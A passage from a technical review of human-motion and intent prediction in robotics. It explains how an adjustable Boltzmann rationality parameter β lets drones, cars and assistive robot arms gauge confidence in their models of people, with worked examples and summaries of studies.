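| Move | Value | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards the goal | 0 | 0.367 | 0.993 |
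| Sideways | −1 | 0.332 | 0.007 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | 0.301 | 0.00005 |

If the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each candidate, one step towards the goal raises its belief in β = 5 to 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.367), or 0.73. One sideways step then cuts it to 0.05, because a sideways step is about 50 times as likely at β = 0.1 as at β = 5, whereas a step towards the goal is only 2.7 times as likely at β = 5 as at β = 0.1. The person would have to take about four more steps towards the goal to bring the belief back to 0.73. The robot therefore loses confidence much faster than it gains it, which is useful when it has to avoid collisions.

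A long run of ordinary steps can cancel that advantage. After 20 steps towards the goal, the odds on β = 5 are more than 400 million to one, and β = 5 would still be more likely after five consecutive sideways steps. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift back towards an even split between updates, so that old evidence counts for less. If each drift moves the belief a tenth of the way to an even split, the belief in β = 5 settles at about 0.97 during a long straight walk, and a single sideways step lowers it to 0.19. A faster drift would make the robot react sooner but would also stop it from becoming very sure.

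### Forecasting with an uncertain β

The robot averages its forecasts over the candidate values of β, as it does over goals. In the example, the forecast chance that the next step is towards the goal is 0.82 after the first step. After the sideways step it is only 0.40, and the other two moves are almost as likely.

For a longer forecast, the computer divides the floor into cells and puts all the probability in the person's current cell. For each future step, it spreads each cell's probability over the neighbouring cells in the proportions that the Boltzmann formula gives for someone standing in that cell. Small differences in a single step compound over several steps. The forecast probability of three steps in a row towards the goal is 0.73 before the sideways step and 0.10 after it.

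Often the robot doesn't know the goal either, so it can keep a joint belief over β and the goal and update it in the same way. Suppose the robot knows of two destinations in a room, one far to the north and one far to the east. A person who can step in any of the four compass directions walks west, towards a destination the robot doesn't know about. A step west is sideways for someone going north and backwards for someone going east. If β is fixed at 5, a single step west raises the robot's belief in the northern goal from 0.5 to 0.99, and the robot predicts with probability 0.98 that the next step will be north.

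With a joint belief over both goals and both values of β, the same step raises the belief in the northern goal to only 0.53 but raises the belief in β = 0.1 to 0.99. The predicted probability of a step north is then 0.27. The robot still does not infer that the person is heading west, but it no longer plans as if their goal were certain.

A joint belief is practical if the unknown has only a few possible values. Walking speed can take any value, so Fisac and colleagues kept a running average of recent measurements and updated β as if that average were the true speed.

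### From a forecast to a flight path

The small drone in Fisac and colleagues' example had to stay outside a 30 cm square centred on the walker, at any height, so it couldn't fly over them.

The planner works with a simplified drone that can change its velocity instantly. A real drone strays from the plan because it has momentum and draughts push it about. An existing method called FaSTrack calculates in advance how far it can stray. It models the drone as chasing a planned position that moves in whatever way is hardest to follow, while disturbances are as strong as the designer allows for. This gives a box around each planned position and a controller that keeps the drone inside it.

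For each moment of a possible path, the planner adds up the forecast probabilities of all the positions where the person could collide with a drone anywhere in the box. If the total exceeds 1%, the planner rejects that point and every path that continues from it. Someone has to choose a threshold above zero, because the Boltzmann formula gives every movement some probability, and a drone that accepted no risk might have nowhere to fly.

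The number that matters is the probability of a collision at any time during the flight. To calculate it exactly, the planner would need the probability of every walk the person might take, which is too slow. Fisac and colleagues use the worst single moment instead:

P(collision on the path) ≈ the highest P(collision at time t) over all t

The true probability can't be lower than this, but it can be much higher. Suppose a path has ten moments with a collision probability of 0.9% each. The planner scores the whole path at 0.9% and accepts it. If the ten risks were independent, the total would be 8.6%. They aren't, because someone who is in the way at one moment will probably still be in the way at the next, so the true figure should be between 0.9% and 8.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, but point out that the drone keeps replanning as the forecast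 changes, so it isn't committed to a path that later turns out to be dangerous.

They describe the resulting flights as collision-free with high probability. The box covers the drone's own worst-case errors, as long as disturbances stay within the assumed limits. However, the 1% applies to single moments rather than to a whole flight, and only if the forecast of the person is right.

### The test on recorded walks

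To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed each one while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the adjustable β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10 in three settings.

In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal that was in the drone's model of them. All three versions of the drone did about equally well on travel time and on safety, which Fisac and colleagues measured by the closest distance to the person. In the second, people had to walk around a coffee spill that the model didn't include. The version with the adjustable β almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer to the person and took longer to reach their goal. In the third, people walked to two goals that were in the model and then back to their starting point, which wasn't. The closest distances were similar, but the adjustable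 version was several seconds faster.

The drone with β = 0.05 came closer to people at the spill, even though a low β should make a robot cautious. This is probably because a low β describes someone who picks a new direction at random with every step. After eight steps of 25 cm, such a person is typically about 70 cm from where they started, whereas someone who walks in a straight line has covered 2 m. At β = 0, with four directions to choose from, the formula gives an eight-step walk straight in any one direction a probability of 1 in 65,536. The forecast spreads out but stays centred on the starting point, which a real walker soon leaves.

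The two fixed values are also easy to beat. Fisac and colleagues chose them as opposite extremes to show the typical failures, so the test doesn't show whether an adjustable β does better than a sensible fixed one, such as 1. They didn't test the simplest alternative, which is to assume that people keep their current speed and direction. Predictions made that way would adjust to a swerve almost at once. And since the walks were recordings, nobody could step aside for the drone or stop to look at it. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person, but as a demonstration rather than a comparison.

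### When the belief changes too late

Even a good update takes a few observations, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated how long a robot might have to wait, in the worst case, to reach a correct belief. They treat the learning algorithm as a system whose state is the robot's belief and whose controls are the person's movements. A computer searches for the movements that would delay a correct belief the longest. A person who could move in any way might hide their goal indefinitely, so the search can exclude movements that would be very unlikely for someone with that goal.

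In one example, a robot car has to turn left at an intersection while an oncoming driver either goes straight or turns. The car at first guards against both possibilities and later commits to a plan for one. In simulations with a hand-picked commitment time of 0.33 seconds and a starting belief that favoured the wrong manoeuvre, the average gap between the cars at their closest was −1.55 m, which means a collision. When the car waited for the worst-case learning time before committing, the gap was 0.54 m. A car that guarded against both possibilities throughout kept a gap of 0.73 m but made less progress. The unknown here was the driver's manoeuvre, but the same analysis works for β.

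*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) had earlier made the forecast depend less on having the right belief. The robot ignores moves whose probability is below a cut-off and treats the rest as equally possible at every step. With a cut-off of 0.1 in the example with three moves, the forecast after the first step contains only a straight walk to the goal. After the sideways step, all three moves are above the cut-off, so the forecast covers everywhere the person could get to by any sequence of them, including by the steady sideways walk that a low β makes so improbable. The weakness is that the robot leaves no room for a swerve until the person has started one.

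### Several people at once

The number of possible combinations of movements grows very quickly with the number of people in a room. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, therefore made a separate forecast for each person, with a separate β, and combined only the collision probabilities:

P(collision with anyone) ≈ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

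Here p₁ is the probability of a collision with the first person, and so on. If three people each pose a risk of 0.5%, the total risk is 1.49%. A planner with a 1% threshold would therefore reject the path, although it would accept the same path if only one of them were in the room.

The formula treats people's movements as independent. This causes little error when the risks are small, because 1.49% is close to the 1.5% that would result if no two collisions could happen together. A bigger problem is that each forecast ignores how people step around one another. Bajcsy and colleagues rely on β to handle this. When two people swerve to avoid each other, both depart from the model, so the robot's confidence in both forecasts falls and it gives them more room until they have passed.

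In one trial of this method, two volunteers walked across a lab while two small drones flew between goals. The forecasts widened as the people moved around each other, and one drone waited for a person to go by. To keep the drones apart, the system ranked them, and the lower-ranked drone treated the other's planned path as a moving obstacle. In a simulation of a 25 by 20 m area of the Berkeley campus, five robots took 98 seconds to reach their goals among ten pedestrians. The simulated pedestrians avoided each other and the robots, but the robots' model of them left out this avoidance. Neither trial included a fixed-β version for comparison, so they are evidence that the system runs in real time and weaker evidence that adjusting β kept it safe.

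In the simulation, a forecast took about 0.15 seconds per person. Someone walking at a normal 1.4 m/s covers 21 cm in that time, which is a problem for a robot that moves at a similar speed.

### A faster version on graphics hardware

In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) removed most of this delay by simulating a crowd of possible walkers for each person. The program draws 8,192 pairs of a β and a goal from the robot's belief, one for each simulated walker. It then moves every walker repeatedly, choosing each step at random with the Boltzmann probabilities. The share of walkers that end up in a cell, after a little smoothing, is the probability that the person will be there. A graphics card can move all the walkers at once because they don't affect one another. Lu and colleagues model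 the belief as in a 2020 journal article by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, and let both β and the goal change during a walk.

With five values of β, ten goals and 96 possible movements, forecasting ten steps for one person took 0.008 seconds on a graphics card, or about 125 forecasts a second. The same method took 2.49 seconds in ordinary Python code on the computer's main processor, about 300 times as long. Compiling the code for the main processor cut the time to 0.23 seconds, and moving it to the graphics card made it about 29 times faster again.

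Lu and colleagues tested the system with a wheeled robot that patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 m room while people walked to randomly chosen places. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system made 11 forecasts a second for the whole group, and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s. With two people and a planner that reacts faster but plans less far ahead, the robot reached 1.1 m/s. The drone in the 2018 tests planned its flights at no more than 0.25 m/s.

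At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts for several people covered most of the free floor. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast movements for anyone the camera detected standing still. But if a standing person suddenly sets off, the robot does not account for this until the camera detects the movement. They also reset the belief about a person to an even split whenever that person left a goal.

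The system is less strict than the 2018 one in other ways. It penalises places where the collision probability is 10% or more, ten times the earlier threshold, and it has no tracking-error bound. To combine the forecasts for several people, it takes the highest probability in each cell. If two people each have a 9% chance of being in a cell, the map shows 9%, although the chance that at least one of them will be there is about 17% if they move independently.

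Lu and colleagues attribute the near misses in their trials to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and the people, and suggest adding a tracking-error bound. Some forecasts also ran straight through obstacles because the value function left them out. Lu and colleagues don't report the number of near misses, and they didn't run a robot with a fixed β in the same room, so they showed a large gain in speed but did not measure the gain in safety.

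### When people respond to the robot

In the trials by Lu and colleagues, people often changed their movements because of the robot, an effect the model doesn't include. Leaving it out may not be safe, because Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* that people who react to a robot often don't get out of its way.

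Stratton and colleagues had 80 people, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse, work in pairs in a 3.5 m square. The pairs built towers from blocks at tables around the edge while a robot crossed back and forth between the tables. The researchers measured how much the people and the robot each did to avoid collisions, and at both sites the robot did significantly more. In Michigan, where the robot was small, people's movements on average made a collision slightly more likely, and many people reached around the robot. The robot in Toulouse weighed over 200 kg, and people there were more cooperative, though the two groups also differed in other ways. Fisac and colleagues' decision not to count on cooperation looks right for a small robot in a tight space.

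The same experiment compared five ways of predicting people's movements. None used a Boltzmann model with an adjustable β, but the results bear on how much better forecasts help. Assuming that people keep their current velocity gave the smallest average error at both sites, 1.15 m in Michigan and 0.93 m in Toulouse, compared with 1.20 m and 1.09 m for a neural network. Smaller errors didn't go with higher productivity. People and robot together got the most done when the robot ignored the people completely, though that robot caused more discomfort than the one with the neural network.

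According to Stratton and colleagues, one reason is that the average error doesn't show what kind of mistake a forecast makes. If the forecast underestimates how fast someone is walking, the robot may try to pass in front of them and block their way. A low-β forecast is prone to this mistake because it predicts that the person will dither on the spot.

### What a low β leaves open

When the estimate of β falls, the robot can tell that its model fits the person's movement poorly, but not why. The person may be pacing while on the phone, walking briskly to a place that isn't on the robot's list of goals, avoiding a spill or making way for the robot. Tracking errors also lower the estimate, because they make a straight path look crooked.

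The update can't separate these cases because it uses only the probability of each movement, which depends on the movement's value. In the example with three moves, a step to the left and a step to the right are both worth −1. Someone who alternates between left and right therefore produces exactly the same belief about β as someone who always steps left. The first person is erratic, but a robot could forecast the second well by extending their recent path.

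Fisac and colleagues suggest re-estimating the rest of the model when confidence falls. This helps if the model can represent the real cause, such as a change of walking speed. If the person swerves to avoid a spill and the model cannot represent spills, the new estimate will account for the swerve with something else, such as a goal further to the left.

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed that β can stay low because the robot's model is wrong, even when the person is rational. In their simulations, a robot car merged into a roundabout next to another driver, whom it modeled as reacting to its movements. The car estimated β as it drove, choosing between 0.1, 1 and 20, and an emergency controller took over when a collision became possible. Tian and colleagues then replaced the model with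 one in which drivers ignore the robot. The simulated driver was perfectly rational and reacted to the robot as the original model predicted, but the new model couldn't account for those reactions, so the estimated β stayed low. The emergency controller was active for an average of 24.7 time steps per run, compared with 4.7 under the original model. A car that prepared for everything the driver could physically do needed it for 23.3, so using the wrong model did not reduce the car's reliance on the emergency controller.

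It never crashed, however. In another test, Tian and colleagues kept the reactions in the model but removed the estimate of β. The robot car then collided in 25% of runs when paired with a distracted driver, who held steering and acceleration constant whatever it did. With the estimate restored, it had no collisions.

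## What a robot does when its confidence is low

When a drone has low confidence in its forecast of where a person will walk, it can predict a wider range of paths and keep its distance. In shared autonomy, the person and the robot may be controlling the same arm, so the robot can't move away from the person's actions. It has to decide how strongly to steer and whether to learn from the person's last action.

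### Handing back control

In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm stopped helping when none of its known goals explained the person's commands. The arm couldn't detect this from an ordinary probability distribution over those goals, because the best-fitting goal can get a probability close to 1 even when it explains the commands badly.

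Their method therefore estimates a separate β for each goal g. It starts from the detour rule described earlier, with D as the cost of the detour for someone who wants g.

The likelihood of the path contains exp(−βD), which favours a low β when the detour is long. It also contains β^(tk/2), where t is the number of time steps so far and k the number of values in each command. This second factor favours a high β, because a higher β packs the probability more tightly around the best path. The two balance at

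β_g = tk / (2(D + λ))

The constant λ comes from a prior that favours low values, and it keeps the estimate finite when there is no detour. Because t is in the numerator, the robot's confidence in a user who makes small errors at a steady rate doesn't fall just because the user takes a long time.

The robot picks the most probable goal and sets its own authority weight to

w = 1 − min(1, 1/β_g)

It gives no help when β_g is 1 or less, takes half the control at 2 and 80% at 5.

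Suppose each command consists of three numbers, ten steps have passed and λ is small enough to ignore. The person is heading for something the robot doesn't know about, so their path counts as a detour of 30 for one known goal and 40 for the other. With β fixed at 1, the robot's belief in the first goal would be above 0.9999. If the robot estimates β instead, it gets only 0.5 for that goal and 0.38 for the other, so it leaves the person in full control. If the detour for the first goal were 5, the estimated β for that goal would be 3 and the robot would take two thirds of the control.

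β depends on the units of cost, so doubling every cost would cut the robot's share from two thirds to one third even if the person behaved the same way. A designer has to account for this when choosing the scale of any cost function, including one the robot learns later.

If the robot's confidence β_g is below a threshold for every known goal g, it asks for demonstrations. It fits a neural-network cost function to them with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and adds the learned goal to its list of known goals. The new goal can be a skill, such as pouring, or a place to reach.

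Zurek and colleagues tested the method with 11 people, most of whom had a technical background. The pandemic ruled out a real robot, so people moved a simulated arm with a keyboard. They reached for a goal the robot knew, reached for one it didn't, and poured from a cup, a task that was also unknown to the robot. Each person worked without assistance, with the new method, and with a blending method that helped more as the robot's hand got closer to the predicted goal.

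For the known goal, the new method took fewer key presses than no assistance (p < 0.0001) and did about as well as blending. In the two unknown tasks, it took less effort than blending (p = 0.0005) and kept people closer to the path they had been asked to follow (p = 0.005). The new method performed almost exactly like no assistance in these tasks, as it should. The blending robot kept pulling the hand towards a known goal near the person's route. Its movements looked efficient in the pouring task because it forced people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

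People then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task and tried again with the robot's help. Pouring took much less effort than it had without assistance (p < 0.0001). The simpler reaching task also took less effort, but accuracy didn't improve. Some of the drop in effort may have come from practice, since people had already attempted each task several times before the robot learned it.

Fu and colleagues use a cruder test for a missing goal, in which a push counts as unexplained only if it is more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every listed goal. A push towards an unlisted object 60 degrees to one side of a listed one would therefore go undetected. When the test detects a mismatch, the language model that lists the goals uses it in its next proposals, so the robot may find the missing goal without a demonstration. Fu and colleagues also cap the robot's belief in any goal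 at 0.95. If there are two goals and each push multiplies the odds by 2.7, three pushes towards the less likely goal are then enough to make it the more likely one, however long the robot has favoured the other.

### Learning less from a push

Sometimes the robot does the task and the person only steps in to correct it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup and someone pushes the arm away from their body. The robot's objective accounts for the cup's height above the table but not its distance from people. If the push also lowers the cup a little, the robot infers that this person likes cups close to the table.

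The usual learning rule causes this mistake. The robot works out how the push would bend its planned path, takes the resulting change in each feature, ΔΦ, and adjusts its cost weights θ:

θ_new = θ_old − α ΔΦ

where α is the step size. Any push that changes a known feature changes its weight, whatever the person meant by it.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed checking first whether the push was an efficient way to change the feature. If u is the actual push and u* is the weakest push that would have produced the same change, then

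β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

with k again the number of values in a push. Suppose someone pushes with a force of 1 downwards and 3 sideways. A downward push of 1 would have lowered the cup just as much, so with k = 3, β is 3/18, or 0.17. The person probably wasn't trying to change the height. If the sideways part is only 0.2, β is 37.5, and they probably were.

To turn β into a probability, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a real arm once during a movement, in order to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body. The researchers knew what each person had meant to change, so they could pretend afterwards that the robot lacked that feature and see what β would have been. It was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature (p = 0.0017). From these data they fitted one curve for the β of relevant pushes and another for irrelevant ones. The new learning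 rule is

θ_new = θ_old − α p ΔΦ

where p is the probability that the push was relevant. It depends mainly on β, and also on how well the new weights explain the change. With p near 1, this is the old rule, and with p near 0 the robot learns nothing.

Another 12 people then corrected a robot that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had a feature for the fault in only half the tasks. The researchers showed people the path they should teach and measured how far the robot's features ended up from those of that path. When the robot lacked the feature, its features ended up significantly closer with the new rule than with the old one (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two rules did equally well. The new rule keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one. People noticed less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046),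 but they didn't think the robot understood the task any better or completed it more successfully.

The test was also favourable in that the curves for relevant and irrelevant pushes came from the same kind of arm, with corrections to the same kinds of feature. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a longer paper on the same experiments, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) warn that without such calibration data, results can depend heavily on two hand-set constants. They add that they can't yet automate the calibration.

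Low confidence has nearly opposite effects in these two methods. The joystick user gets full control, while the person who pushes the arm sees it return to its old plan. Returning to the plan makes sense if the push was an accident, but if the person wanted the arm further from their body, the robot has detected a problem and does nothing to correct it. The 2020 paper suggests that a robot working with someone could stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every hypothesis, but its experiments don't test this.

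### Planning around the emergency controller

Some robots have an emergency controller, or shield, that overrides the planner when the next action could lead to a state where a collision might be unavoidable. The shield accounts for everything the other person could physically do, so it doesn't depend on the Boltzmann model being right. But hard braking is unpleasant and delays the robot, and a planner that doesn't take the shield into account will keep triggering it.

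*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) accounts for the shield when planning. Its planner minimizes the expected cost over the driver's possible intentions, values of β and actions, calculated from what the car would actually do, including any override by the shield.

Suppose overtaking carries a penalty of 10 if the other driver keeps to their lane, but 60 if the driver drifts across and the shield brakes. Waiting carries a penalty of 20. A planner that ignores the shield always overtakes. But the average penalty for overtaking is 10 + 50p, where p is the chance of a drift, so the car should wait if p is above 0.2. If p is 0.05 for a high β and 0.3 for a low one, the car should wait once it assigns the low β a probability above 0.6, even if no emergency has arisen.

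The planner also accounts for the car learning more as it drives. It can plan to follow the other driver for a few seconds, then overtake if that driver settles into one lane. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so Hu and colleagues keep a tree of at most 70 points and choose branches that lead to clearly different outcomes. They also tested a simpler version that, like hindsight optimisation, assumes the uncertainty will vanish after one step. In one highway example, that version drove more cautiously than the full one.

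The tests covered 50 simulated highway overtakes and 50 intersections against recorded paths of human drivers, plus 50 overtakes against a simulated driver who reacted to traffic. On average, the planner reduced the driving cost by at least 16% compared with a standard planner that had the same shield and forecasts but didn't account for future overrides. On the highway, it also did better than a planner with an added penalty for getting close to the other car.

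The driver model leaves out reactions to the robot, and recorded drivers can't react. The simulated driver could react, and the planner still performed better, perhaps because unexpected reactions lowered β and made the car allow for more kinds of behaviour. Since the shield works independently, a wrong belief about the driver mostly makes the drive slower and less comfortable. The car's safety depends on the shield's own assumptions, such as accurate measurements of the other car's position.

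### A different β for each situation

A robot could also expect people to be less precise in some places than in others. Someone guiding an arm through a narrow gap may be clumsy there and accurate everywhere else, and a low β in the gap would then be no reason to suspect a missing goal. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* makes β a function of the state s:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) c(s))

where c(s) is the cost of being in state s and the sum runs over the states along the path. Both β(s) and c(s) are weighted sums of features.

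Only the product of β and the cost affects the probabilities, as with Merker and colleagues' separate β for each feature, so data from one person can't separate their preferences from their lapses. The proposed solution is to record several people doing the same task, label the data by person, and assume they share a reward but make mistakes in different places. The shared weights are then the reward. If everyone is careless in the same places, preferences and lapses still can't be separated.

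The formula also predicts, oddly, that people favor places where they do badly. Suppose two routes both cost 2, and β is 1 on the quiet route and 0.5 on the crowded one, where people make more mistakes. Multiplying each cost by its β gives 2 and 1, so the model gives the crowded route a probability of 0.73. Applying β(s) to each action separately would avoid this, because a low β would then only make the choice at that spot more random.

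The only test so far used simulated agents that followed the model exactly in a small grid world, and the method recovered their settings fairly well. The 2024 paper also describes a plan to use recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, but that experiment didn't go ahead, so there is no evidence yet that the model describes people better than a single β.

### Confident errors

Handing back control and learning less from a push both rely on β falling when the robot's list lacks what the person wants. But β falls only if the person's behaviour looks poor for everything on the list. Suppose someone wants a glass that stands directly behind a mug, and only the mug is on the robot's list. Every push towards the glass is also a perfect push towards the mug, so D is zero in the formula that Zurek and colleagues use. With λ = 1, ten steps and three values per command, β is 15, and the robot takes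 93% of the control. It will keep steering for the mug, and the person may not find out until the robot's hand stops there.

Bobu and colleagues observed such an error in their 2020 experiments. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, and the robot compared each movement with 19 combinations of three features: efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, the robot was highly confident in the right answer for ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own body, which wasn't one of the features, the robot had low confidence in every combination. But from a different starting position, some people who were avoiding their own body also happened to stay clear of the laptop. For a demonstration like this, the robot was highly confident that the person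 cared about the laptop.

Other people in the same task took a short path past the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again. Varied examples can therefore expose the mistake, but a robot in someone's home may have to act after seeing only one. A longer list of hypotheses makes the problem worse because it contains more possible explanations for any single movement. If a robot adds a new skill whenever its confidence is low, each addition makes the next missing goal harder to detect.

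A robot's confidence can also be too low. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's cost function favoured moving it straight down to the table and keeping it there. After a single demonstration, the robot was unsure even though it had the right feature. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could mistake a very noisy operator with a known goal for someone attempting a new task. That would be a serious weakness for users with a tremor, who might lose the robot's help because of the condition that makes them need it. The 2020 paper adds that its method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a failure of the Boltzmann model.

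### Checking confidence against outcomes

Recent work deals with overconfidence by comparing a system's confidence with its accuracy. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) does this for a device meant to steady the movements of people with tremor or ataxia, a disorder of coordination. A neural network used two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data to predict which of 21 kinds of action, such as reaching or pouring, a person would do next. On kitchen recordings of 32 people, it was right about 40% of the time, but its average confidence was about 80%.

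One remedy, called temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. This is the Boltzmann formula with 1/T in place of β, applied to the machine's predictions instead of the person's choices. Temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.40 to 0.07. Fitting a flexible curve to the top score cut it to 0.04. Neither method changed the network's accuracy.

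The device acts only if the corrected confidence reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the confidence scores above it are off by at most 0.04, at least 76% of its actions will be right. But 0.04 is the measured average over all predictions, so the error could be larger among the few that pass a high threshold. Gaus and colleagues would rather the device miss a chance to help than push the wrong way, because without assistance it just follows the user. They tested the rule on recordings, so no user experienced the effects of a wrong decision.

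*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) tested calibrated confidence with people. A vision-language model chose among five instructions, such as putting a block in a bin, and was right 79% of the time. It was underconfident, and temperature scaling cut the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.40 to 0.08. A second model then generated the robot's movements.

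Twelve people used a small robot arm to sort and stack blocks, half the time with objects the robot hadn't been trained on. Without help, they succeeded in 83% of trials. When the robot's authority depended on its calibrated confidence about the instruction, success fell to 44%. The robot could correctly infer what the person wanted and still do it badly, and it interfered more when its confidence was higher.

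Du and colleagues therefore added a measure of the robot's ability. The second model generates four possible movements, and its ability score c is high if they are smooth and close together. With p as the confidence about the instruction, the authority weight is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−[5(pc − 0.4) − δ]))

where δ runs from 0 when the two commands agree to 1 when they are opposite. If p is 0.9, c is 0.3 and the commands agree, the robot gets 34% of the control. Without c in the formula, it would get 92%. Success rose to 92% of trials with this rule. Each method had 48 trials, so the advantage over no help amounts to about four trials, while the advantage over confidence alone is far too large to put down to chance. The ability score has a blind spot of its own, since four movements that make the same mistake will look capable.

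All the tasks were on the robot's list, so calibration did not have to handle missing goals. Calibration is only guaranteed to match confidence to accuracy on cases like those used to fit it. If no one in the fitting data reaches for an unlisted glass behind a listed mug, the corrected confidence can be as wrong in that situation as the original.

Someone could also move the glass. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer to arrange the objects on a table so that noisy commands towards one are hard to mistake for commands towards another. In simulation, goal inference was more reliable with these layouts than with ordinary ones. But the computer can only separate goals on its list, so the list would have to include the glass.
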